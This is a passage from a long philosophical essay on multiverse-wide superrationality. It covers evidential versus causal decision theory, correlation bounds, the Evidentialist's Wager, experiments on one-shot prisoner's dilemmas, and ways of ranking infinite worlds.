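The variance of a yes-or-no choice is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which is never more than 1/4. The *n* variances therefore add up to at most *n*/4, and the covariances have to add up to at least −*n*/4. There are *n*(*n* − 1) of them, counting each pair in both orders, so

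$$\text{average covariance} \ge -\frac{n/4}{n(n-1)} = -\frac{1}{4(n-1)}$$

For two agents, the lower limit is −1/4, which they reach if each is equally likely to cooperate or defect and they always make opposite choices. The lower limit is −1/76 for twenty agents and about −1/4,000,000 for a million. The upper limit is 1/4 for any number of agents, because they can all make the same choice.

If all *n* agents are equally likely to cooperate, an average agent's cooperation can lower the number of other cooperators she expects by at most one, but can raise it by as many as *n* − 1. Oesterheld suggests that someone who is unsure whether the correlation is positive or negative should therefore act as if it were positive, because her choice matters little if it is negative. He grants that whether and how this argument works depends on how she spreads her credence over the possible covariances.

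The limit applies to averages, so it may not hold in our own case. For example, a population could contain 999,999 agents who always make the same choice and one contrarian who always makes the opposite one. The average covariance would be almost as high as it can be, yet if the contrarian cooperated, she could be sure that everyone else had defected. Oesterheld allows for this by assuming we have no reason to think we are special.

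Averages can also hide a difference between value systems, which is worse for his argument. Suppose a large population is split into two equal camps with different values. Members of the same camp all make the same choice, the two camps always make opposite choices, and each camp is equally likely to be the one that cooperates. Exactly half the population cooperates every time, so the number of cooperators has zero variance and the average covariance is exactly at the limit, which is very close to zero for a million agents. But Δ*s* is 1 and Δ*o* is −1 for every agent, which is about the worst case for cooperating.

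With more camps, the worst case is milder. If there are ten, and each acts as a single block that is as likely to cooperate as not, we can apply the limit to the ten blocks instead of the individuals. The average Δ*o* then can't fall below −1/9, however many agents the camps contain. A cooperator therefore can't rely on the limit for the protection she needs, and the case against a negative Δ*o* has to rest on the lack of any reason why agents with other values would do the opposite of what she does.

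### When are two decisions linked?

Buhler tries to state what two players would have to have in common in *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. A player, Alice, cooperates with Bob on superrational grounds if she gives enough credence to two propositions. One is that their decisions are "entangled", so that whatever one of them does is evidence that the other does the same. The other is that entanglement ought to count in a decision, which evidentialists accept and causalists reject. Entanglement in turn has three requirements:

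1. Alice and Bob have compatible decision theories.
2. They form beliefs in similar ways, so that in this situation similar inputs would give them similar beliefs, and neither can change this alone.
3. They have seen compatible evidence.

Two followers of EDT can fail to be entangled, since one may believe that they are and the other may not.

How much credence is enough depends on the payoffs, and Buhler works this out in a companion document, *Appendix*. Let α be Alice's credence that she and Bob are entangled, and let Γ be her credence that Bob cooperates if they aren't. The chance that Bob cooperates is α + Γ(1 − α) if Alice cooperates and Γ(1 − α) if she defects. The difference is α, so Alice's credence in entanglement equals Δ.

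With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Alice should cooperate if α is greater than 1/3, whatever Γ is. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition becomes

$$\alpha > \frac{\Gamma + 1}{\Gamma + 3}$$

which lies between 1/3 and 1/2. She now needs an opinion about what an unconnected Bob would do, because defecting gains her 2 if he cooperates and only 1 if he defects. In the first game it gains her 1 in both cases. Γ drops out whenever each player's payoff is simply the sum of what she does for herself and what the other does for her. The suffering-reducer's dilemma has this form, so she doesn't need to know how generous unconnected strangers are.

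One commenter questioned why it matters how the players arrive at their beliefs. If Alice and Bob have the same decision procedure and the same beliefs, including the belief that they are alike in this way, they should cooperate even if they formed those beliefs in different ways. Buhler replied with an example in which Bob cooperates no matter what. Alice might cooperate because she believes their decisions are linked, but she would be wrong, and she could have exploited him by defecting. The commenter is right about what Alice should do given her beliefs, since EDT works with her credences, but Buhler's requirements concern whether those credences are reasonable.

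Another commenter objected to calling two causalists entangled when they both happen to defect. Buhler replied that a causalist facing his perfect copy *is* entangled with it and merely ignores this when he chooses, while two unrelated causalists do defect by coincidence. So sharing a decision theory doesn't by itself correlate two agents' choices. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that accepting superrationality correlates an agent with everyone else who accepts it.

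The ratio is also sensitive to small differences in how likely an agent is to meet each requirement, because it has to meet all three. Suppose an agent with other values is half as likely as a like-minded agent to meet each requirement, given that it meets the earlier ones. Δ*o*/Δ*s* is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, and the suffering-reducer should cooperate. If it is a fifth as likely, the ratio is 1/125 and she should defect, but she can't check any of these figures.

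### Looking for evidence about correlations

If she can't check, she might still look for evidence. That seems risky for an evidentialist, since the postal worker's news about the other players removed her reason to cooperate. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* works out which kinds of evidence such an agent should want.

He sets aside cases where agents predict each other. More exactly, he assumes that apart from a player's own choice and its effects, nothing the player can observe correlates with what the other does. Now let Carol wonder how strongly her choice bears on Alice's, and let *e* be any permitted evidence, such as whether Alice uses a similar algorithm. Because *e* is equally probable whichever option Carol takes,

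$$\sum_e P(e)\,\Delta_e = \Delta$$

where Δ*e* is the correlation once *e* is known. Learning *e* can raise or lower the correlation, but on average it leaves it where it was. Evidence about what Alice has actually *chosen* is different. Once that is settled, Carol's choice has nothing left to indicate, and Δ is sure to fall to zero. An evidentialist can therefore study how alike two minds are without expecting to lose her reason to cooperate, although studying what they decide could cost her that reason.

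In symmetrical cases, Finnveden's results agree with common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and they think Δ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Paying is worth 50 cents in the first case and loses 70 cents in the second, so on average it loses 10 cents. If each could find out which case they were in, paying only in the first would be worth 25 cents on average, so each should be willing to spend anything less than that to find out.

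But correlation can be asymmetric. Suppose Alice has already seen good evidence of what Carol will do, Bob has seen evidence about Alice, and Carol has seen evidence about Bob. Alice's choice may then still give her evidence about Bob's, while Bob's gives him none about hers. Finnveden sets Δ at 0.5 from Alice to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Alice, and at zero in the reverse directions. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

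Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, but sending Bob money is a mistake. Bob's choice is evidence about Carol's in the same way, so if Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol. If Alice sends money to Carol instead, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice. Finnveden concludes that an agent should help those who regard their own choices as evidence about that agent's choices.

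He then lets each agent pay 10 cents to learn if a particular link is real, meaning that Δ is 1 rather than 0, with each answer equally likely. Working through his figures gives Alice these results:

| Alice's policy | She pays | She expects from Bob | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Send to Bob** | $1.00 | $0 | −$1.00 |
| **Send to Carol** | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| **Send to Carol if Alice's link to Bob is real** | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
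| **Send to Carol if Carol's link to Alice is real** | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Suppose Alice checks that her choice bears on Bob's before she spends anything, as seems natural. Her policy is then evidence that Bob also checks whether his choice bears on Carol's, and that he keeps his money if he finds it doesn't. If Alice instead checks whether Carol's choice bears on hers, that is evidence that Bob checks whether Alice's bears on his, and pays her whenever it does. So an evidentialist should investigate who could see a connection to *her*, and need not ask whose choices hers are evidence about. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says that it still puzzles him.

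His rule would exclude some potential partners in the multiverse. A civilisation that has already worked out what agents like us decide will not regard its own choice as evidence about ours, so we probably have no evidential reason to help it, however much it could do for us.

Finnveden also asks what kind of successor an EDT agent would build. Suppose Alice can deploy either a program that always defects or one that cooperates when its own choice is good evidence about its counterpart's. Each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10, and there is a 50% chance that Bob deploys the cooperative program. Alice's cooperative program would pay, because it expects to gain $5 by giving up $1. But if Alice's choice of program is no evidence about anything on Bob's side, she does better to deploy the program that defects. An EDT agent wants its successor to help those with whom the agent itself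 was correlated, and doesn't care about any new correlations the successor may have. Someone who hopes to leave the question to wiser descendants therefore can't assume that the descendants' correlations will give her a reason to want them to cooperate.

### What people do

Experiments can show whether anyone treats a choice as evidence in the way the argument requires. Hofstadter's game was an early, informal experiment in which fourteen people defected and six cooperated. Some of the reasons Oesterheld reproduces are plainly causal. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate, but he defected, reasoning that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Martin Gardner defected with regret after comparing the game to Newcomb's problem. Among the cooperators, Chris Morgan tossed a coin, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought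 the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. None of the cooperators Oesterheld quotes gave superrationality as a reason.

Shafir and Tversky's experiments (1992), which Oesterheld reports from a later paper by Pothos and colleagues, were better controlled because the same people played with and without information about the other player's choice. They defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 63% when they knew nothing. If players without information had simply weighed up the two possibilities, they would have defected between 84% and 97% of the time, however likely they thought each possibility was. Their much lower rate is consistent with treating their own choice as evidence of the other player's.

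Altruism and concern for reputation explain the pattern poorly. Players with those motives should be most willing to cooperate after learning that the other player has cooperated, but cooperation fell from 37% when they didn't know the other's choice to 16% when they knew the other had cooperated. The usual explanation is that the players were simply irrational. They may have seen that defecting was better when they knew what the other had chosen, but failed to work out, when they didn't know, that it was better whichever choice the other had made. The percentages fit this explanation as well as they fit the evidential one.

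Fischer (2009) found that people who thought their opponent was more likely to make the same choice as they did were also more likely to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Evidentialists would behave this way too, since they cooperate once the chance of a match is high enough. But people's choices could also shape their expectations, since someone who has decided to cooperate out of decency may then assume that other people are decent. To separate these two explanations, an experimenter would have to change how similar people believed they were to their opponents and see whether their choices changed as well.

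People also cooperate in single games for reasons that have nothing to do with similarity. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) found that choices varied with a subtle cue that somebody might be watching, a video image of another participant. Others point to cultural norms, and Yudkowsky doubts that people can set aside their concern for the other player just because the instructions tell them to.

The evidence from everyday life is no clearer. Leslie thought evidential reasoning might help get people to vote, through thoughts like "What if everybody in my party stayed in bed?", and Drescher thinks people take such considerations into account without having a theory of them. A commenter on *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* argued that causal reasons, such as signalling, better explain choices like voting and recycling. Oesterheld doubts such everyday intuitions, and infers from his doubts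 that people who do take the argument seriously don't correlate strongly with the average person.

None of this is much evidence about distant minds. The experiments test whether people *treat* their choices as evidence of what others will choose, but the size of Δ depends on whether those choices *are* evidence. A causalist and her exact copy will choose the same way even if neither cares about the correlation. The players were also all human and mostly hadn't thought about decision theory before, whereas the strangers who matter belong to other species and have thought about it. Adding more players would still only show how members of one civilisation behave.

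That limitation helps both sides of the argument. By Neal's formula, a reader who considers herself typical of Hofstadter's friends and knows how all twenty of them chose has a Δ of at most 1/21, or about 0.05, with the next person to play. Cooperating in the twenty-player game requires a Δ of 0.13, so she should now defect. But twenty answers to a letter in 1983 are almost no evidence about what share of distant civilisations cooperate, so knowing them hardly reduces whatever correlation she has with those civilisations.

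## Infinite worlds, and acting when unsure which decision theory is right

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is right should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

Their main example, Moral Newcomb, replaces the money with doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The transparent box holds one dose. The opaque box holds ten if a 99% reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and none otherwise. Under EDT, taking the opaque box alone saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, so 8.8 lives are at stake. Under CDT, taking both boxes always saves one more life than taking the opaque box alone, so one life is at stake.

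The argument has three premises:

1. The agent should give EDT some credence, because well-informed decision theorists still disagree about it.
2. Many other agents who reason as she does probably face similar choices. If EDT is right, her choice is evidence about how many lives they save as well. If CDT is right, they make no difference to what she should do.
3. Someone who is unsure which theory is right should hedge. If far more is at stake on one theory, and her credences in the two aren't too far apart, she should choose the option that the high-stakes theory favours.

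Someone with only 1% credence in EDT who considers her own boxes alone compares 0.01 × 8.8 with 0.99 × 1 and takes both boxes. She would break even if EDT's stakes were 11.25 times higher. If her one-boxing raises the probability that each of *N* other agents one-boxes by 1 percentage point, EDT's stakes rise to 8.8 × (1 + 0.01*N*), and she breaks even at *N* = 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues think there could easily be that many such agents, since by one estimate the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future human lives.

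The premise that we should hedge between decision theories needs the most defence. Suppose the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, with a 99% reliable predictor. EDT values both options at $990,000 and is indifferent, while CDT favours taking both boxes by $980,000. Someone who is 90% sure of EDT should surely take both, since she loses nothing if EDT is right and gains a lot if it isn't, but EDT alone can't explain why. Now suppose a book from the year 10,000 contains a conclusive proof of the correct decision theory, and reading it costs $5. EDT and CDT each recommend keeping the $5 and acting at once, though they disagree about which act to choose. Yet refusing to pay seems reckless when lives are at stake.

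These cases suggest that some sense of "ought" takes account of an agent's uncertainty, but they don't show that she should weigh the theories by their stakes. Another pair of cases comes closer to showing this. If the opaque box may hold a million doses and the transparent box holds a stick of gum, most people feel she should leave the gum. If the transparent box instead holds a million doses, and the opaque box may hold another million plus the gum, most people feel she should take both boxes. EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases and CDT recommends two-boxing, so neither theory matches both reactions. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people one-boxed more often when EDT's stakes were higher.

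To hedge, however, she needs a rule for weighing decision theories, and she may be unsure of that rule too. Under a rival rule, she would act on whichever theory she finds most likely, which for most two-boxers means ignoring EDT. She would then need another rule to choose between those rules, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and do not solve it. They argue that *if* she should hedge, she should generally follow EDT.

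### From saving lives to serving strangers' values

Suppose the suffering-reducer has 10% credence in EDT and 90% in CDT. If CDT is right, cooperating loses her 1 unit. If EDT is right, cooperating gains her values 100 units across all the agents whose choices correlate with hers, after she subtracts everyone's sacrifices. Weighting each theory's verdict by her credence in it, she values cooperating over defecting at

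$$0.1 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 1 = 9.1$$

She should therefore cooperate, and she should do so at any credence in EDT above 1/101, or just under 1%.

The 100 has to be a net figure because near-copies count against cooperating here. In Moral Newcomb, they strengthen the case for one-boxing because they save more people.

In the earlier example of a million agents, with a correlation of 0.01 between like-minded agents and 0.001 between others, EDT's net gain from cooperating was 8,999. Any credence in EDT above 1/9,000 would then be enough to favour cooperating. But with a correlation of 0.00005 between agents with different values, EDT favours defecting by 501. EDT and CDT then agree, so the wager gives no reason to cooperate to someone who thinks the correlation ratio is too low.

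MacAskill and colleagues extend the argument to agents who are unsure whether CDT or FDT is right. The stakes may differ in that case because FDT ignores correlations that don't come from shared reasoning.

The wager applies differently to self-interested agents. Someone who plays Newcomb's problem for her own money gains nothing when people in other galaxies find their boxes full. She might still hedge over her own boxes. With a 99% reliable predictor and the usual prizes, one-boxing is better by $979,000 under EDT and worse by $1,000 under CDT, so she should one-box if her credence in EDT is above about 0.1%. But she has no reason to cooperate across the multiverse, because a distant stranger's help is worth nothing to her. An altruist who shares the strangers' values already has a causal reason to help them. The wager matters most to people like the suffering-reducer, who care about what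 happens everywhere but value only one thing.

### Are the two theories on one scale?

The calculation above treats a unit of value under EDT as equal to a unit under CDT. Such comparisons are very difficult between moral theories. A person torn between consequentialism and an ethics of strict duties has no obvious way to compare five deaths under one theory with a broken duty under the other.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare because they don't tell an agent what to value. EDT and CDT differ only over which probabilities to use, so an agent should use the same values for both. A moral view may supply those values. If a theorist instead has to reconstruct them from her preferences, MacAskill and colleagues show how to derive a common scale from a theorem by James Joyce that covers both theories.

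This might look like rigging the comparison in EDT's favour. Suppose we put total and average utilitarianism on one scale by making them agree about a world with one inhabitant. In a world with *n* people, total utilitarianism then counts a benefit to everyone *n* times as heavily, so it nearly always wins. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can also favour CDT. In their example, an agent can send $10,000 to charity for certain, and perhaps another $20,000 from an opaque box. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the sums, always chooses as she does, and gives to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. CDT then has $10,000 at stake and EDT only $4,800. (The twin isn't strictly necessary, since EDT would have only $9,600 at stake without him.)

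A causalist who gives EDT a 10% chance of being right also gives a 10% chance to the view that good news is a reason to act. If she accepts the common scale of value but still objects that no amount of good news is a reason to act, she disagrees either with hedging between decision theories or with giving EDT as much as 10%.

### How small a credence can decide the matter?

With a billion agents and the same favourable correlations, the threshold falls from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 9 million. Someone almost certain that CDT is right would then have to cooperate because of a theory she hardly believes, which looks like Pascal's mugging.

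Oesterheld's reply about the blue balls doesn't work here. If CDT is right, the strangers' choices give her no reason to cooperate, however many of them match hers. The risk depends on a single philosophical question, so adding agents doesn't spread it.

A better reply is that few people have good grounds for such a tiny credence. Nearly a third of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured one-boxing, so someone who gives one-boxing a 10% chance of being right isn't relying on a remote possibility. This reply doesn't help someone whose credence is one in nine million. She can object that if high stakes let such an unlikely theory determine her choice, they could do the same for theories that nobody has thought of yet, and she has no idea what those would recommend.

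In *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, Treutlein (2018) presents three wagers in favour of acting on this idea. The case for cooperating depends on at least three claims that an agent might doubt: that a non-causal decision theory is right, that the universe is large, and that her choice is evidence about agents with other values. She could try to hedge her uncertainty about each. If she is wrong about the decision theory, or if there is nobody else out there, she loses only what she sacrificed by cooperating.

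Hedging over the correlation is riskier. Suppose that in the population of a million, Δ*s* is 0.01 and she doesn't know whether Δ*o* is also 0.01 or zero. Cooperating gains her 98,999 in the first case but loses her 1,001 in the second. For cooperating to be worthwhile, she therefore needs a credence of about 1% that her choice is evidence about agents with other values. As before, a larger population doesn't lower the credence she needs.

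### When the effects might be bad

MacAskill and colleagues argue that if most correlated agents tended to do the opposite of what she does, EDT would recommend two-boxing in Moral Newcomb. The stakes would still be higher for EDT than for CDT, so the wager would favour two-boxing too. They regard positive correlation as the natural assumption for anyone with no reason to think herself special. CDT would determine the choice only if positive and negative correlations balanced exactly, which they think would be a striking coincidence.

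This argument moves too quickly from the actual numbers to what the agent expects. She may be sure that the numbers don't balance and still have no idea which is larger. If she gives each possibility equal credence and the stakes are the same size, the effects of other agents' choices cancel in her expected value, and her decision depends only on CDT. But this requires her credences to be almost exactly equal. Suppose the others' choices are worth 10,000 to her if positive correlation dominates and −10,000 if negative correlation does. With 51% credence in the first possibility, she expects to gain 200. Weighted by a 10% credence in EDT, that gain is 20, which outweighs a causal loss of 0.9.

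Agents who reason exactly as she does but want the opposite pose a different problem. Suppose that for every suffering-reducer there is someone who wants as much suffering as possible, and that her choice correlates equally with both. Cooperators who pick a beneficiary at random will then help each side equally often, so for every 100 units she gains, she loses 100. The cooperators' sacrifices also cancel, because those who want suffering give up the suffering they would have produced. She is left with little more than her own loss of 1, as a causalist would be. Cooperators can reduce this problem by avoiding goals that many others hate. Evolution also gives some reason to expect that more creatures dislike suffering than want it.

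A 51% guess about minds she has never encountered is a weak basis for a decision. Some philosophers would deny that she has any precise credence here, and would represent her uncertainty with a range. Suppose she can say only that if EDT is right, cooperating is worth somewhere between −50 and 100. With 10% credence in EDT, its overall value to her lies between

$$0.1 \times (-50) - 0.9 = -5.9 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1 \times 100 - 0.9 = 9.1$$

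Because the range includes both losses and gains, neither option ranks above the other. Under CDT alone, she had a clear answer, a loss of 1, but she no longer has one once she gives EDT some weight.

If she ignored EDT to get a definite answer, she would be rejecting a theory because it is inconvenient. Defecting doesn't avoid the problem, because it is just as much evidence about distant agents as cooperating is. If the objection succeeds, it removes her reason to cooperate without giving her a reason to defect.

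The width of the range depends on what she does. Building an art-loving society could be a mistake if many of the strangers hate art. Resolving to help once she knows more about what they want seems less likely to backfire. But someone who distrusts all estimates about distant minds may think that even this resolution could do more harm than good.

### Why finite changes disappear in an infinite total

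These calculations assume a finite number of agents. If there are infinitely many, it is unclear whether any act makes the world better or worse. Nick Bostrom explains why in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). An infinite world may contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many sad ones, but one person can affect only a finite amount of value. In standard arithmetic, adding or removing a finite amount leaves an infinite total unchanged.

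*infinities in ethics*, a short article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of saving the whales. In an infinite world, there will be infinitely many whales whether or not you save them. If the existing whales are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and five more appear, we can renumber the old ones from 6 upwards and give the new ones 1 to 5. Every number still has exactly one whale, so by the usual definition of size there are as many whales as before. Even replacing each whale with a hundred makes no difference, since we can still number them all. And subtracting an infinite amount of bad from an infinite amount of good has no definite answer.

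A causalist has a promising response to this problem because her own effects are finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson find in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2022) that many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds let an agent who can affect only a finite part reason as if only that part existed. On such a view, the suffering-reducer's 1 unit is worth 1 again. They also say that physical scenarios in which an act has infinite predictable effects are improbable but possible, and that such scenarios create serious unsolved problems.

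Such cases are much harder for an evidentialist to set aside. In an infinite universe with infinitely many duplicates of her, her choice is evidence about what all of them do. Bostrom discusses this idea as "class action", in which the agent treats her choice as one made by the whole class of agents like her. She can reply that an infinite amount of value depends on her choice. But she still needs a way to compare the results, because infinitely many units of value and a hundred times as many add up to the same total.

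### An endless row of worlds

Imagine an endless row of worlds starting with the suffering-reducer's own. Suffering-reducers live in the odd-numbered worlds and art-lovers in the even-numbered ones. Each can produce 1 unit for her own values or 100 for the other group's, and all of them choose alike. By the suffering-reducer's values, the row looks like this:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | … | Total |
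|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All defect** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … | Infinite |
| **All cooperate** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | … | Infinite |
| **Difference** | −1 | +100 | −1 | +100 | … | Undefined |

If she adds the differences from left to right, her running total is −1, 99, 98, 198 and so on, rising without limit. But because there are infinitely many losses and gains, she could also count two hundred losses before each gain, and her total would fall by 100 in every round. The sum depends on the order of the terms, so it has no definite value. EDT's part of the wager is therefore undefined, and so is any average that includes it.

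#### Growing regions

*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* lists several proposals for ranking infinite worlds and treats expansionism as the leading one. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed a version in 1997, which Frank Arntzenius adapted to expected values in 2014. The agent compares her options within larger and larger regions centred on herself. One option is better than another if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size.

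In the row of worlds, cooperating is ahead as soon as the region includes World 2. After *k* pairs of worlds it leads by 99*k*, so with a 10% credence in EDT the expected gain from cooperating is 0.1 × 99*k* − 0.9, which is always positive. Someone with a credence of one in a million would need a region of just over 10,000 pairs before cooperating came out ahead. Since the row never ends, any credence above zero is enough, which makes the worry about tiny credences as serious as it could be. MacAskill and colleagues point out that it also no longer matters if the two theories' scales of value differ by some finite factor.

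Imperfect correlations slow the growth of cooperating's lead but don't stop it, as long as Δ*o*/Δ*s* is above 1/100. Below that ratio, cooperating falls further behind as the region grows.

Expansionism's verdict also depends on where people are located. If the same people, with the same lives, were rearranged so that two hundred losing worlds came before each winning one, expansionism would favour defecting. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. MacAskill and colleagues accept the conflict, citing Amanda Askell's finding that Pareto, combined with other plausible assumptions, makes many pairs of infinite worlds impossible to compare. They therefore conclude only that, in the infinite case, anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept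 a view that supports the wager.

The method also has a problem in some kinds of multiverse. Everett branches are not at any spatial distance from the agent, so a growing region of space never reaches them. An agent would have to order or weight them another way, for example by their quantum probabilities.

#### Infinite numbers and discounts

Bostrom considers a different approach based on hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If ω is the infinite number of pairs in the row, cooperating is worth 100ω and defecting is worth ω. The suffering-reducer can then multiply the difference by her credence in EDT, and the result, 0.1 × 99ω − 0.9, is positive. MacAskill and colleagues say that this approach also supports the wager, though Arntzenius raises difficulties for the approach. The problem of order partly remains, because the value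 of such a sum depends on the sequence of running totals.

She could also give less weight to distant worlds. If she multiplies the value of each successive world by a further factor *d*, between 0 and 1, the difference has a finite total:

$$-1 + 100d - d^2 + 100d^3 - \dots = \frac{100d - 1}{1 - d^2}$$

Cooperating is better whenever *d* is above 1/100. At *d* = 0.5 its advantage under EDT is about 65, so she needs a credence in EDT of about 1.5% to cooperate, and one in a million is no longer enough. But it is hard to see why suffering should matter less because it is further away, and MacAskill and colleagues don't consider theories that discount by distance leading contenders. A variant called limit-discounting compares the options as *d* approaches 1. Cooperating is still better under this variant, but its advantage grows without limit, so tiny credences can decide the matter again.

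Infinite worlds create problems for nearly everyone who adds up value. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *A Stranger Priority* that they "puncture the dream of a simple, bullet-biting utilitarianism", and that existing theories sometimes break down rather than just give strange advice. So causalists can't treat these problems as an objection to EDT alone. Their task is easier, though, because they only need a way to handle finite changes, while evidentialists have to compare infinite ones.

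### If everything possible exists

Even a perfect method for ranking infinite worlds would not help if every choice led to the same reality. The physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis raises this possibility. Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*, explains the hypothesis as the claim that physical and mathematical existence are the same. On this view, our world is one mathematical structure among all the others and exists in the same sense as a dodecahedron.

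If every possible world exists, someone almost exactly like the suffering-reducer cooperates in some worlds and defects in others. She learns from her own choice which kind of world she is in, but nothing about which worlds exist. If she cares only about reality as a whole, EDT therefore gives both acts the same value. Causal decision theory does too, because nothing she does can add or remove a world.

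An FDT agent could reply that no possible world contains her exact procedure choosing differently. But in some worlds a slightly different procedure makes the other choice, and those worlds contain whatever her choice leaves out, so the complete collection would be the same whichever option she chose.

The suffering-reducer could restore the difference between her options by giving some worlds more weight than others, for example by favouring those with simpler mathematical descriptions. Suppose the weights add up to 1, with half going to worlds of suffering-reducers and half to worlds of art-lovers. If her cooperating raises the share of cooperators in each half by 2 percentage points, her values gain 0.5 × 0.02 × 100, or 1, and lose 0.5 × 0.02 × 1, or 0.01. The quantities are finite again, and whether she should cooperate depends on the correlation ratio, as it did in a large finite population.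 But that ratio now depends on how she weights the worlds. If she gives most of the weight to worlds full of her near-copies, defecting may be better. She can't determine the correct weights from the worlds themselves, because on this hypothesis they all exist equally.
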